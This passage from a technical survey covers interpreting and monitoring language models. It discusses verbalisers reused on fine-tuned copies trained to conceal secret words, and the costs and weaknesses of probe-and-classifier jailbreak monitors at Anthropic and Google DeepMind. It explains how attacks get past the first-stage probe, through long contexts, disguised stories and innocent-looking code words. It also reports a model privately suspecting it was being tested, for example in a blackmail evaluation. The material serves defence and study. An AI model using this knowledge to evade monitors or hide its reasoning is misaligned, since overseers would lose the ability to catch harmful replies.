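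Describing fewer tokens also makes training a verbaliser harder to justify. At the assumed 60 seconds per token, the verbaliser makes up for its 576 GPU-hours of training after three or four 10,000-token transcripts if the auditor describes every token. If the auditor describes only 500 tokens per transcript, it takes about 70 transcripts. An auditor should therefore decide which tokens to read before estimating N.

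### When the target model changes

Developers update and fine-tune their models often, so the total cost depends on how long a trained interpreter stays usable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually trained their verbalisers on early versions of Claude models and saw them transfer well to other versions, but they did not study this carefully.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested it on four open models. They applied each released verbaliser and its reconstructor, without further training, to 20 fine-tuned copies of its target, each of which had learned to conceal a secret word. They measured how much the FVE changed, both on neutral sentences and on prompts that asked for the secret word. They also measured the activation shift:

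shift = average squared distance between the copy's and the original's activations / variance of the original's activations

Both models receive the same text, and all activations are first scaled to the same length. A shift of 0 means fine-tuning changed nothing, and a shift of 1 means it moved the activations by about the typical distance between the original model's activations for different neutral texts and their mean. The table gives the median shift and the average change in FVE.

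| Target model | Shift, neutral | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

For three of the four models, the verbaliser worked about as well on the copies as on the original. The FVE rose in several cases, perhaps because the copies' activations were more uniform and so easier to rebuild. The FVE of Llama's verbaliser fell a lot on the secret-word prompts, but it had started higher and was still about the same as that of Qwen's verbaliser on the original Qwen.

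All these copies came from light fine-tuning. But Qwen2.5-Coder was pretrained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and the original Qwen verbaliser was no longer usable on it. A change that large requires training a new verbaliser, which means spending T again.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring the activation shift before reusing a verbaliser, since this only requires running both models on the same prompts. But the shift is a rough guide. Gemma-3-27B lost little FVE despite a shift of 0.516, and Qwen's FVE rose despite a shift of 0.300. Measuring the FVE as well is safer, and their test used only 80 descriptions, from 20 prompts with four tokens each.

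The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. On neutral text, the Llama copies seemed to lose only 0.075, a quarter of the loss on prompts related to their fine-tuning. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't know which prompts are related to it, so a good result on neutral text may not apply to the prompts that matter most. A good FVE also doesn't guarantee that the descriptions mention what is new in the copy, although verbalisers did often name the secret words of copies they had never trained on.

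Training a verbaliser is sometimes worthwhile only if several models can share it. Suppose an auditor has to examine ten fine-tuned copies of a model and read 5,000 activations from each. With the assumed 60 seconds, the break-even point is 34,600 activations. A separate verbaliser for each copy would describe only 5,000 activations, too few to justify training it, but a single verbaliser for all ten would describe 50,000, which is enough.

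A short period of extra training may be enough where reuse alone works poorly. Blasi Núñez and colleagues further trained two verbalisers on the differences between the activations of fine-tuned copies and those of the original model. They used six copies and some word analogies for training, then tested the verbalisers on seven other copies. The share of descriptions that named the right secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. One round of extra training can serve many copies if they resemble those used in training.

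For Activation Oracles, retraining on the altered model can even be counterproductive, as it was in the secret-word test described in the previous section.

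## Monitoring a deployed model in real time

A live monitor checks a model's prompts and replies while people are using the model, so that the developer can stop a harmful reply before it reaches the user. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, a monitor that approves each token before release has 20 milliseconds per token to keep up. A monitor that checks only the prompt or the finished reply has more time, but the user has to wait while it runs.

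The monitor also adds compute to every exchange, though the great majority are harmless, so developers measure this compute as a share of what the model itself uses. It must rarely raise false alarms, because they can block legitimate requests. Finally, its error rates must stay low on kinds of traffic missing from its training data.

Anthropic's first classifiers against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) were separate language models that checked prompts and replies. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the compute and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

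### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful exchanges and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the exchanges it flags would be harmful.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
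|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Perfect detection would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise it to nearly half. A developer therefore needs to know how a detector performs at very low false-alarm rates. The usual summary of a classifier, the area under the curve of detections against false alarms, gives these rates almost no weight. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a logarithmic version that weights false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 1% as heavily as those from 1% to 10%.

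Confirming that a monitor has a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless test data. If the monitor raises no alarm on 30,000 harmless exchanges, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.01%, but only for traffic like the test data.

### Which methods are fast enough

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the computation a probe needs for a model with 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers at each layer. A linear probe on all layers does one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token. The table compares this with other methods from earlier sections, assuming the target model has 27 billion parameters and does about two operations per parameter for each token.

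| Method, applied to every token | Operations per token | Share of the target model's own computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all layers | 0.4 million | 0.0007% |
| SAE encoder with 65,536 directions, one layer | 540 million | 1% |
| Matching pursuit for 100 features, same dictionary | 54 billion | 100% |
| Verbaliser the size of the target, 130 tokens per description | 7 trillion | 13,000% |

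Probes and SAE encoders fit the budget because they are already trained and each answer takes a single pass. A solver would double the computation, and its 100 steps must run one after another. Mendoza-Smith, whose encoder was over 100 times as fast as the solver, recommends the encoder for live use and the solver for offline analysis. A verbaliser also has to write its description one token at a time. Sampling methods for attribution must run the target model hundreds of times per reply.

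An SAE encoder tracks thousands of features without labelled examples, but a probe is usually the better choice for a known kind of harm. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) in which SAEs did worse than simple linear probes on unfamiliar data. Both methods failed on new combinations of features in synthetic tests.

Probes can also perform as well as some separate language models that use more compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several detectors on prompts seeking instructions for biological weapons. Their best low-compute probe used about 0.1% of the main model's compute. It did better than a separate classifier that used 2% and worse than one that used 9%. A detector made by retraining a copy of the main model's last layer used about 4% and roughly matched a separate classifier that used 25%. The compute figures for the probe and the retrained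 layer are illustrative because the model's architecture is confidential.

### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

A monitor that can interrupt a reply needs a score at every token, but training labels usually apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless passage and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared passage.

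Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this with two changes. They average the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. They then weight the training loss at each token t by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ sets how strongly the weight favours high scores. With τ = 1 and scores of −3, −3 and 3, the last position gets 99.5% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the probe pays almost no penalty for its low scores on the harmless beginning. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end incurs nearly the full penalty, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to block a reply.

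During deployment, a running average replaces the 16-token window, so the monitor stores only one number between tokens. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks when it used all layers, and more when it used fewer. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

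### Long and unfamiliar inputs

Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds of traffic. Some tests used long prompts, which were harmless requests or attacks surrounded by computer code. The harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. Others used disguised attacks, which a language model had rewritten as parts of stories.

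| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean score | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
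| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

Averaging token scores fails on long attacks because harmless tokens dilute the signal. Suppose each harmless token scores −1 and each of 50 harmful tokens scores 5. The mean is 2 in a 100-token prompt but about −1 in a 100,000-token prompt. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the many small weights on harmless tokens can still add up to more than the few large weights on harmful ones.

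Taking the highest score over short windows avoids dilution but causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If a harmless window has a one in a million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt with 100 windows has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a false alarm. With 900,000 independent windows, the chance is 59%. This probably explains the 13.6% in the second row. That probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

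Kramár and colleagues selected the probe in the fifth row for further tests. It takes an attention-weighted average within each 10-token window and uses the highest result. Training on long prompts worked about as well as training on short ones but cost 22 times as much. The choice of architecture mattered far more than the random starting weights. Replacing the mean linear probe with the best design lowered their weighted test error from 0.064 to 0.025, while choosing the best of 100 training runs typically lowered it by only 0.003.

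These findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. But the error rates were measured on test sets, not live traffic, and they would be too high for a monitor that blocks requests on its own. In the earlier base-rate example, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 7,000 false alarms per million exchanges, and only about 1% of alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

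### Passing suspicious exchanges to a slower reader

A second stage can remove most of these false alarms. The probe scores every exchange and passes on only those that look suspicious, so it can have a high false-alarm rate. The average cost per exchange is the probe's cost plus the second stage's cost multiplied by the share of exchanges passed on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as serving the model, the second stage costs 25% as much, and the probe passes on 5.5% of exchanges, monitoring adds about 1.5% to the cost of serving.

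Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built such a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange, and a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the suspicious ones. The final score for these is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The classifier receives the prompt and the reply together because attackers had disguised replies with code words that look innocent without the prompt, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents.

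They ran the system in the background on production traffic for a month starting in December 2025. The table compares it with their earlier designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Compute, relative to the first row | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals on production traffic |
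|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. In the third system, the small classifier used 77% of the compute because it had to read everything, and the probe eliminates nearly all of that. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

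The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the first system's rate, the expected number of high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts is 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none is about 12%. Anthropic also compares the refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of its original classifiers, but the table's version of that older design already refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the probe.

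Google DeepMind's version accepts the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to the second stage, a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

### The first stage limits what the others can catch

If the probe flags 95% of harmful exchanges for the second stage, and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. Even a perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%. An attacker who can fool the probe doesn't have to fool the stronger second-stage classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raise this concern about multi-stage monitors in general.

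They also note that probes might be easier to attack than separate classifiers, because probes depend on the model under attack. Anthropic argues the opposite, that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than the model's output. People spent 1,736 hours attacking the full system, which gives Anthropic's view some support, but those attacks tested the probe and classifier together. Google DeepMind's probes missed many disguised attacks, which is a reason for caution.

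Setting a low threshold for the probe makes it miss fewer harmful exchanges, but gives the second stage more to check. Checking a random sample of the exchanges that the probe cleared helps much less. In the base-rate example, a probe that misses 5% of harmful exchanges misses five per million exchanges, so a random sample of 10,000 cleared exchanges would have only about a 5% chance of containing one. Deliberately attacking the monitor is therefore a much better way to find the kinds of harmful exchanges it misses.

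Per-case methods become practical once the first two stages have reduced the number of exchanges to examine. The table applies Anthropic's rates to a million exchanges and adds a third stage for later investigation.

| Stage | Exchanges | Time available | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1,000,000 | Milliseconds per token | Probe |
| Review | 55,000 | A short pause in the reply | Fine-tuned language model |
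| Investigation | 500 | Hours or days | Verbaliser on selected tokens, then a sparse solver or activation patching |

An investigator can use the third stage to find out why an exchange triggered the alarm and whether the same cause might affect other exchanges. Confirmed mistakes can then become new training examples for the probe.

### Choosing which tokens to describe

Even for 500 exchanges, describing every token takes a lot of compute, and most descriptions are about the local text rather than the threat. In September 2026, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* compared 247 scores for predicting which tokens would have relevant descriptions. Thirteen were single signals from one run of the target model, such as uncertainty about the next word, the spread of attention, or the size of the activation. The other 234 combined two signals with different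 weights. The researchers tested the scores against 4.7 million descriptions from 14 combinations of four models and four datasets.

The structural model from the previous section (the regression on a token's position and role) beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. On the lying test with Llama-3.3-70B, it ranked a relevant token above an irrelevant one 94% of the time, compared with 68% for the best signal. On the datasets where relevant descriptions were uncommon, the researchers described eight tokens per transcript. When they chose the tokens with the structural model, 49% of the descriptions were relevant, compared with 39% for the best combination of signals and 19% for random choice.

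The signals have two practical problems. First, whether a high or low value is the warning sign depends on the threat. Models tend to be certain of the next word inside an injected instruction but uncertain where they are withholding a secret word, so a rule that looks for uncertainty can do worse than chance. Second, in seven of the ten combinations where relevant descriptions were uncommon, the token ranked highest by the best single signal was never relevant. This was often because it was a token, such as the first in the text, whose activation has an unusual form regardless of the content.

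Chat structure may be a less successful guide on live traffic, because each dataset places its threat in a fixed part of the conversation, which the structural model can learn, whereas a real attacker can move it. A sensible choice is to use part of the budget on the tokens that separate the user's message from the reply, which the selected signals ranked highly on three of the four datasets, and to spread the rest over different roles. The first-stage probe's score at each token could also serve as a guide, since it is already available, but the study did not test it.

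### What a sample of tokens misses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used random samples of tokens to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They described 50 tokens from the responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

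This measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts as showing awareness of a test on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its written output, so a monitor that reads only text would have found nothing. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate for ordinary coding could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate slightly above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence that the model recognised the test.

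The blackmail test was the only one where the model voiced its suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and random sampling seems to have missed much of that suspicion, as described earlier. If the suspicion takes up 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 tokens. But more sampling might not be enough, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion did not mention it.

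Counting a transcript as aware after a single positive description also makes the result depend on the number of descriptions. If each description has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, 50 descriptions give a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a transcript, and 300 give a 26% chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested. A developer could use it this way on a deployed model by describing the same number of tokens from a sample of each week's traffic and investigating any sudden rise.
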